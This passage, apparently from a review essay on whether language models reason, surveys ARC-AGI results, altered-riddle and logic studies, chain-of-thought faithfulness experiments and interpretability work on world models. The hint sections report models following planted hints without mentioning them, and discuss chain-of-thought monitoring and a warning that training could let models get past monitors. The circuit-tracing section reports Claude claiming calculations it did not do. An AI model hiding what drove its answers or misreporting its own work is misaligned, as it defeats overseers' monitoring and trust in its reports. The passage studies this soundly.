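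Apple's researchers deliberately excluded such tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student does. Excluding tools is reasonable for testing what the network does by itself. The results with code are more relevant for judging what AI systems can accomplish, since agents can normally run programs.

### Visual puzzles and unfamiliar games

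The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests measure whether a model can work out a rule it has never met, whereas long puzzles mainly test whether it can keep going without a mistake. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of the first version. Every task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The third version consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions that takes compared with people.

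ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for models from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

These scores rose quickly. In the 2025 competition, which drew 1,455 teams, the best entry solved 24% of the hidden tasks in the second version, for 20 cents a task. When the third version came out, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, which Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, then raised to 30.2%.

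In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, as Brian Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World*. The adapter accounted for more than a third of the higher score, so comparing two models fairly requires knowing which harness each one used.

The records of play are more informative than the total scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes opposite failures. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory of the game too soon and keep it even when it was false. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. A few months later, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for the reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found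 that once such a model has worked out how a game functions, it generally finishes in about as many actions as a person.

A high score on grid puzzles doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. In a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, reasoning models did extremely well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles, but with the help of "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine. Suppose the rule is to keep the largest shape, and in every example that shape also contains the most blue squares. A model that counts blue squares will pass until the largest shape is red. Mitchell's standard, the right answer for the right reason, was meant to address this problem, and scoring only the final grid can't show whether a model meets it.

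The objection is weaker against the interactive games, where a player who acts on a false theory soon sees it fail. The difference may show in the two lowest rows of the table, where Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solve about 80% of the second version and almost none of the third. Perhaps much of their skill is specific to grid puzzles, or perhaps they can infer rules but can't explore a game for long enough to do so.

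The three leading models have no such gap. Their developers may have trained them on similar games, which would make the result less impressive. But a system that could only retrieve solutions to familiar problems should not score over 97% on games whose rules it has to discover. For the best models, these scores are the strongest evidence in this group of tests against a strict version of the retrieval hypothesis.

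### Altered riddles and everyday logic

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can identify what kind of thinking a question calls for. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) began with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The researchers then removed the trick. In the new version, he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

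Nine models attempted both versions of the riddles: GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5. They answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

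Models seem to fail the altered riddles because they memorised the originals. When given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this pattern if models were retrieving remembered answers, and it is more specific than a general drop in accuracy.

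However, none of the models had its extended reasoning mode switched on, and the prompt asked for a definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measured the models' first response. A reasoning model might catch the mistake by rereading the question, but Fascendini and colleagues didn't test that.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, did test reasoning models and found nearly the opposite fault. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write variations on a few example arguments, and annotators trained in logic chose 200 for the test. Ordinary people's judgments of some of these arguments differ from textbook logic. One starts from the fact that 2 + 2 isn't 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid in classical logic, where any "if" statement with a false first half is true, but most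 people would find it absurd. Conversely, most people accept that if you may have cake or fruit, you may have cake, although the step isn't valid in standard formal systems.

The researchers compared four reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and a Qwen3 thinking model) with three ordinary models, including versions of OLMo and Qwen3. Where everyday and textbook judgements agree, the reasoning models were almost perfect. On arguments like the one about the blue car, where the two differ, they gave the textbook answer nearly every time. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps were often closer to everyday judgement. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense only partly changed their answers.

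The models applied classical logic correctly, so it would be odd to call this a failure of logic. More likely, training on mathematics and programming has taught them to treat any argument as a formal exercise. Although the researchers assigned the "everyday" labels themselves instead of surveying people, the result still matters for a model that advises someone on what a contract or a doctor's note implies, where the ordinary reading is usually the right one.

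### The same mistakes in people

Many of these studies assume that people reason by general rules and that a system which makes mistakes because of irrelevant details does not. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested that assumption by giving short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of which had publicly available weights. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well when the soup was on the stove but often failed when it was on the table, where it gets colder. Both also kept track of north and south better when the landmark was Chicago than when it was a painting, though the geometry was the same.

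People averaged 71%. In a second group of 70 people, those who made an error often repeated it when asked the question again, and even justified it, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors. The accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, correlated strongly with human accuracy across question types (0.89).

The researchers then looked inside the networks and identified some units that respond to a scenario's particular content, such as soup or paintings, and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content units made the model's answers less human-like, while disturbing the structure units had much less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

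If that is right, sensitivity to irrelevant content can't by itself show that a system doesn't reason, unless people don't reason either. This is a serious problem for the usual interpretation of the kiwi and riddle results, although the riddle study also tested people and found that they erred in a different direction.

However, the experiment on the networks supports a narrower claim, about what makes a model resemble people rather than what makes it correct. The stronger models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, both well above the human average, but their answers resembled human answers less. They may have relied less on pattern matching, or they may have had more and better patterns to match.

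### Older and smaller models

Few of these studies tested the best models of their time, and almost none tested the best models of December 2026. One reason is that models change quickly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 hard questions, of which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 when given 20 attempts at each. Four months later, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and GPT-6 Astra solved 91, with one attempt at each. Another reason is that researchers generally need an open model to disturb units inside a network or read its full chain of thought, and open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results on particular reasoning tasks may not carry over to the newest systems.

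A success in these tests is stronger evidence of what language models can do than a failure is of what they can't. If one model infers the rules of an unfamiliar game, the claim that language models can't do so is false. A failure shows only that a particular model failed under particular conditions, and it is weak evidence about a model two generations later.

Several language models now score above 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, which test the ability to infer rules from a few examples. Song and colleagues therefore go too far in their survey of reasoning failures when they classify difficulty with this task as "fundamental", meaning intrinsic to the design and training of language models. Their account of tests about other people's beliefs may be a better guide to how such failures change. GPT-4 struggled with tasks that young children pass. The later GPT-4o and o1-mini solved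 many of the standard versions but still went wrong after small changes.

Results for old models are more useful when a study tests a range of them, because the trend can still be informative after they are all obsolete. In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered the scores of Phi-3-mini by 63 points, GPT-4o by 32 and o1-preview by 15. A weakness that shrinks this fast as models improve is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

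The decline on long problems looks more persistent. In 2025, models that couldn't run code broke down after a few dozen moves of the Tower of Hanoi. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 15 terms of a random rule without error, but its accuracy was close to chance at 127. The tasks are different, so comparing them doesn't show how far the limit has moved, but in both cases accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

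When models improve, an experimenter can make program-generated puzzles longer instead of writing new ones. Apple published its prompts, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused them with only small changes, so running the same puzzles on GPT-6.2 should be fairly easy. If GPT-6.2 solved the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi move by move without code, Bubeck would be right about that puzzle, and the next step would be to find how many disks it takes for the model to fail.

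## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The experiments so far scored a model's answers. Reading the chain of thought before an answer as a record of how the model got there assumes that writing the text improves the answer, that the answer depends on what the text says, and that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. Writing the text can help even if its content is irrelevant, just as a student may do better in an exam when she hums a tune unrelated to the questions. The answer can also depend on the text when the text leaves something out, just as a student may correctly add up a column of figures from notes that don't mention she copied two of them from a neighbour.

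| Claim about the chain of thought | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Writing it makes answers more accurate | Compare answers given with and without it |
| The answer depends on its content | Replace, swap, alter or remove the steps |
| It truthfully reports the network's computation | Plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it, or compare the text with the network's internal activity |

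Almost nobody disputes that models answer more accurately when they write out their working. Measuring the gain takes care, because a model told to give only its answer may write out working anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore uses a stricter comparison for 29 models, in which the researchers write the opening of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. But even a large gain in accuracy doesn't show that the content of the working matters.

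### Dots and swapped traces

The clearest early evidence that the content of written reasoning may not matter is in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) of New York University. They trained a tiny transformer to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 123, 456 and 531 qualify, because 1 + 4 + 5, 2 + 5 + 3 and 3 + 6 + 1 all equal 10. On lists of 12 entries, the network scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. The dots gave it extra positions at which to add up pairs of entries in parallel.

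The model needed special training to do this, in which half the examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. Without those examples, or with worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, it almost never learned to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from the dots. Dots also can't replace a long sequence of dependent steps, as the theorems on blank tokens imply.

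Large models have since gained the ability without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots between the question and the answer for two large Chinese models. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gain was much smaller on questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24%.

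The researchers also looked at the network's internal activity over the dots. In the atomic number questions, the first number (74 for tungsten) tended to appear over the early dots, the second (6 for carbon) over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the answer depended on this activity, they copied it from the dots of one equation problem into another. The answer changed 35% of the time, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, so most changes produced an answer that was wrong for both problems.

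In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the correct path, and, as the working, a log of the cells that a standard search algorithm had examined. For some models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved.

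| Training examples | Familiar kind of maze | Familiar kind, after reinforcement learning | Unfamiliar, cave-like mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 10.0 | not tested | 0.1 |
| Correct log and path | 79.9 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Another maze's log and path | 83.3 | 99.5 | 11.7 |

So a log can greatly raise accuracy even when it is unrelated to the maze. Models trained on correct logs also sometimes produced a correct path with an invalid log. In a separate experiment with longer searches, the share of correct paths that came with a valid log fell to 52% on the hardest mazes.

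The experiment shows that intermediate text can be useful without making sense to a reader. It is weaker evidence about models trained on sensible text, because training on shuffled logs is likely to teach a network not to rely on them. When only some of the logs were shuffled, accuracy fell before recovering. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if the models had never used the content of the logs, mixing shuffled and intact ones should have made little difference.

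In the group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that the tokens help the model but object to treating them as an explanation. They cite their own study, in which people who saw the traces became more willing to accept wrong answers, and recommend checking the solution instead.

This is good advice, but their argument that "aha" in a model's text can't mark a sudden realisation is too strong. They say the next pass through the network differs only by that one extra token, but each pass also draws on internal activity from every earlier position, which is where Brauer and colleagues found the hidden sums. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a "probe", a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. In DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's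 gpt-oss-120b, backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, but they didn't reliably coincide with the shift. The words are therefore some evidence of what is happening inside the network, but not an exact record of it.

### Steps that make no difference

Other researchers have tampered with the chains of thought of finished models, which tests dependence more directly than changing the training. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), at Northeastern and Berkeley, gave each step a score in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, since updated with newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how far this moved the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

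score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the intact version and from 0.50 to 0.40 in the altered version, the step scores 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

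The second result is as important as the first, because it means that the answer does depend on some of the text. A low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use a step, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. People make such checks too. But the model did fail to use some of the checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier working and left a correct check in place, and the model gave the wrong answer anyway.

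### Hints that go unmentioned

The laboratories have used hints to test whether a chain of thought accurately reports what influenced the answer, which the tests with dots and altered steps don't show. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with a hint added, such as a line of data listing C as correct. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

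*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer least often, at 35.5%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests confuse an incomplete report with a false one, since any short text about an enormous computation must leave things out. When models had room to write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. The study also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps. A model might write arguments for C without mentioning the hint that led it to favour C. The answer would then depend on the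 text, even though the text left out the most important influence.

### Whether hard tasks force a model to write its steps

A model can follow a simple hint without working through any steps, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. But when a problem takes more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass, it has to write out its intermediate results, where a reader can see them.

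Small models seem to depend more on their written reasoning when the task is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, and made the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on harder logic and language tasks. The kind of error also differed between the tests, but the effect of difficulty remained when Jia and Mu used the same kind of error throughout. On school arithmetic, the model usually reached the right answer without commenting on the error, perhaps by going back to the question.

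Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. They compared their probe with a second language model that read only the chain of thought so far. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the recall questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap shrank only from 0.435 to 0.227, so part of its text still lagged behind the answer the network had already reached.

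The best evidence on commercial models comes from a variation on the hint test. Google DeepMind had found that its Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them in their reasoning, but rarely did so when the hint took computation to decode. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated this test with 11 models from six families. One of the harder hints gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

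With simple hints, GPT-5.5 silently chose the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than without a hint, the largest increase of any model. With harder hints, no model's increase was above 5 points. When models did follow a harder hint, they usually wrote out the decoding. This supports the idea that models write out their reasoning when they need it to reach the answer, although some may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or had little reason to try.

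Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints based on multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. This is easier than it sounds, because the hints asked only for the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. Still, one model may be able to do a task silently that another can do only by writing out its steps. Even when models could have followed a hint silently, they usually mentioned it. Every model, on every task, mentioned the hints it followed at least 70% of the time. Dhoot and Hao warn that training a model to get past a monitor could change this.

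The 2026 evidence therefore mostly supports the reply that hard tasks make models depend on their written steps. It doesn't show that every step is needed, and these experiments don't include the strongest models of December 2026.

### What the companies withhold

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For its proof on the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts prepared with another of its models. Readers can check the proof, but they can't tell from the summary how many false starts the model made or which written steps it needed.

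Without the raw reasoning text, outsiders can't measure what share of the steps has no effect on the answer, or insert an error into the original reasoning to see its effect. Hint tests also become ambiguous, because a summary can omit a hint that the raw text mentioned. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.5's high rate of following hints without mentioning them.

The companies can examine the raw text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model judge whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Chains of thought from several leading models scored high on both. But a text can contain a complete and readable argument that the network didn't use, as when Claude said it had added numbers by carrying the 1.

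METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it omits some of the model's reasoning. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. This view fits the experiments better than treating the text as a complete record of the reasoning or as uninformative.

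### Reasoning without a truthful report

An unfaithful chain of thought is a poor report of how the model reached its answer. The text alone can't show that no reasoning took place, because that depends on whether the network had a suitable procedure for getting from the question to the answer. People also give explanations of their thinking that reveal little about how they reached a conclusion, and we don't usually infer that they reached it without thinking.

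The dot experiments are the clearest counterexample to that inference. DeepSeek V3 retrieved two facts and combined them into an answer while processing a row of dots, which contain no written reasoning. The model got most of these sums wrong, so it did poorly by Linzen's standard of reliably applying an algorithm. But it did carry out intermediate steps, and they affected the result.

Unfaithfulness undermines the common argument that a model must be reasoning because it writes pages of sensible working. Checking whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason, as Mitchell wants, also requires looking inside the network. When DeepSeek V3 got one of the two-fact sums wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually find both numbers in its internal activity, but not their total. In those cases the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them, which the dots could not have shown.

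## Studies of world models inside trained networks

Brauer and colleagues could look for a missing sum inside DeepSeek V3 because anyone who has a network's weights can inspect everything it computes. At each layer, the network represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a researcher can record or change any of them. The numbers have no labels, so the hard part is working out what they mean. Researchers have recorded and changed activations to test whether networks trained only to predict sequences form an internal world model of whatever produced the sequences.

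### The Othello board

The best-known case involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on earlier moves across the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as F4 or D6, and was not told the rules or which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the network still erred only 0.02% of the time when retrained without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games.

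To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers ran it on many games and recorded its activations after each move. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from those activations whether a given square was empty, black or white, and tested it on positions it hadn't trained on. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at the layer where it did best. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

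| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, no training | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. But both probes also did much better than guessing on an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

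A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A powerful probe may also compute the board itself. The board follows from the list of moves, so a probe that could recover the moves from the network and replay the game would report the board correctly even if the network had never computed it. That is unlikely here, because the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network.

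Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that such mistakes are common. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the many comparisons it made, it found brain activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the photographs. Probes and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

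Li and colleagues therefore also carried out an intervention, which means changing the network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes too. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there, leaving the other squares unchanged. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise restored part of the original board. The altered representation could steer the network towards moves that were legal on the altered board, whereas its predictions would have stayed the same if it had ignored the representation. Studdiford and Lupyan's disturbance of "content" units was also an intervention.

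The linear probe's poor score was misleading. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which suits a network that has to predict both players' moves. With those labels a linear probe works well, and simple addition and subtraction on the activations is enough to change the network's representation of the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing, because the researcher may have looked for the right information with the wrong labels.

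### Maps of place and time

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, but in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed language models trained on ordinary text. Linear probes could estimate where places are and when historical figures lived from the models' activations for their names. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) write in *From Kepler to Newton* that projecting the network's internal representations onto a suitable plane can reveal a world map.

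This result is a real-world counterpart to the imaginary country whose map a reader could reconstruct from road distances. It is good evidence that text contains enough geography for a network to learn some of it. But it is weaker evidence of a world model than the Othello result, because the map might be a by-product of which place names tend to appear together. Recovering the map with a probe also doesn't show that a model uses it when someone asks which of two cities is farther north.

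### Tracing a single answer

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. Circuit tracing instead starts with one of the model's answers and works backwards to the steps that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model whose addition method was described earlier.

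1. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several apparently unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer. Separate terms covered whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.
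3. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings, which left a diagram of the main steps.
4. The diagram describes the substitute, so they returned to the original model and suppressed or activated the same features to see whether its output changed as predicted.

The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that bypassed the Texas step, but the swap shows that the step affected the answer. The model did this in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Kambhampati could still call this retrieval, since both facts were in the training text, but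 the model had to combine them in the right order.

Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The features also affected the earlier words in the line, so the model was preparing for the ending. The researchers found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

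Researchers also found that Claude uses the steps behind 36 + 59 in other tasks, so the procedure is more general than a stored list of sums. One feature becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

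Researchers can also use tracing to check a model's claims about its own work. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step it reported. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

These examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in the successful cases, the diagrams captured only a small part of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours.

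### Good routes from a bad map

A network can also predict very well from a badly wrong representation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The next turn the networks predicted was valid nearly 100% of the time. The networks usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

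Yet checking whether a model's next moves are valid can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compared which onward routes the networks allowed after different journeys. Journeys that end at the same intersection should permit exactly the same onward routes, and journeys that end at different intersections should permit different ones, although the difference may appear only several turns later. The taxi networks did badly on this test. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. As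 a result, the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A driver with an accurate map can work out a new route from wherever the detour leads, but a network that has learned a patchwork of familiar routes may be unable to.

The Othello networks show how much the training data can matter. On the same tests, the network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches strange positions that skilled players avoid, so a network trained on it benefits more from learning the full rules. But the first network also had 20 million games to train on and the second only about 110,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

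### Orbits without gravity

Vafa returned to the problem with an example from the history of physics. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, so a network that had learned the law should be able to do more than continue an orbit.

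In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits extremely well, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

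In a larger version of the experiment, with thousands of systems, researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the network's predicted forces in each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

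The important result is that the network's predictions were poor. The double-cosine formula doesn't show that the network learned such a law, because the search has to return some formula, and if the predictions are bad enough, the formula will be nonsense. A reasonable objection is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from the orbit. But in the larger test, the researchers included two known forces from each system, which a network that had learned Newton's law could use to work out the rest. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly the same result.

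The researchers suspect that such networks learn only what they need to predict the next item. In Othello, different boards can have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained Mamba, a different type of network, to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves. By Craik's standard, the network has a model that works in the respects that matter for one task but fails on others.

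Learning to predict Othello moves still taught a transformer something about the board that helped with a different task. When it was then trained to say which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu and colleagues, at Stanford, investigated why the orbit network had failed and found that the format of its data was a large part of the reason. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends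 on them.

The first of their three changes was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which was simpler than using fewer intervals, although that also helped. But small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Their second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong positions. Learning to recover from errors also helps with compounding errors in long answers.

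These two changes produced a network that predicted orbits well but still didn't represent force precisely. When the network could see 100 earlier positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing it, as Kepler might have done. The third change limited the network to the two latest positions, which are enough to calculate the next one by Newton's laws. The probe then recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

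So the orbit network's failure wasn't a fixed limit of transformers. The follow-up also shows that a network can have a world model without having learned Newton's law, since Kepler's ellipses describe these orbits correctly and compactly. Good prediction doesn't automatically favour the deeper explanation, and here it favoured the shallower one, since the networks given more positions made more accurate long-range predictions.

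Still, the researchers already knew the answer. Restricting the network to two positions builds in part of Newton's theory, and someone studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't know which restriction to choose. The setup was also simpler than the original, and the evidence that the network calculates forces comes from probes, so it has the weakness of all probe evidence.

### What carries over to frontier models

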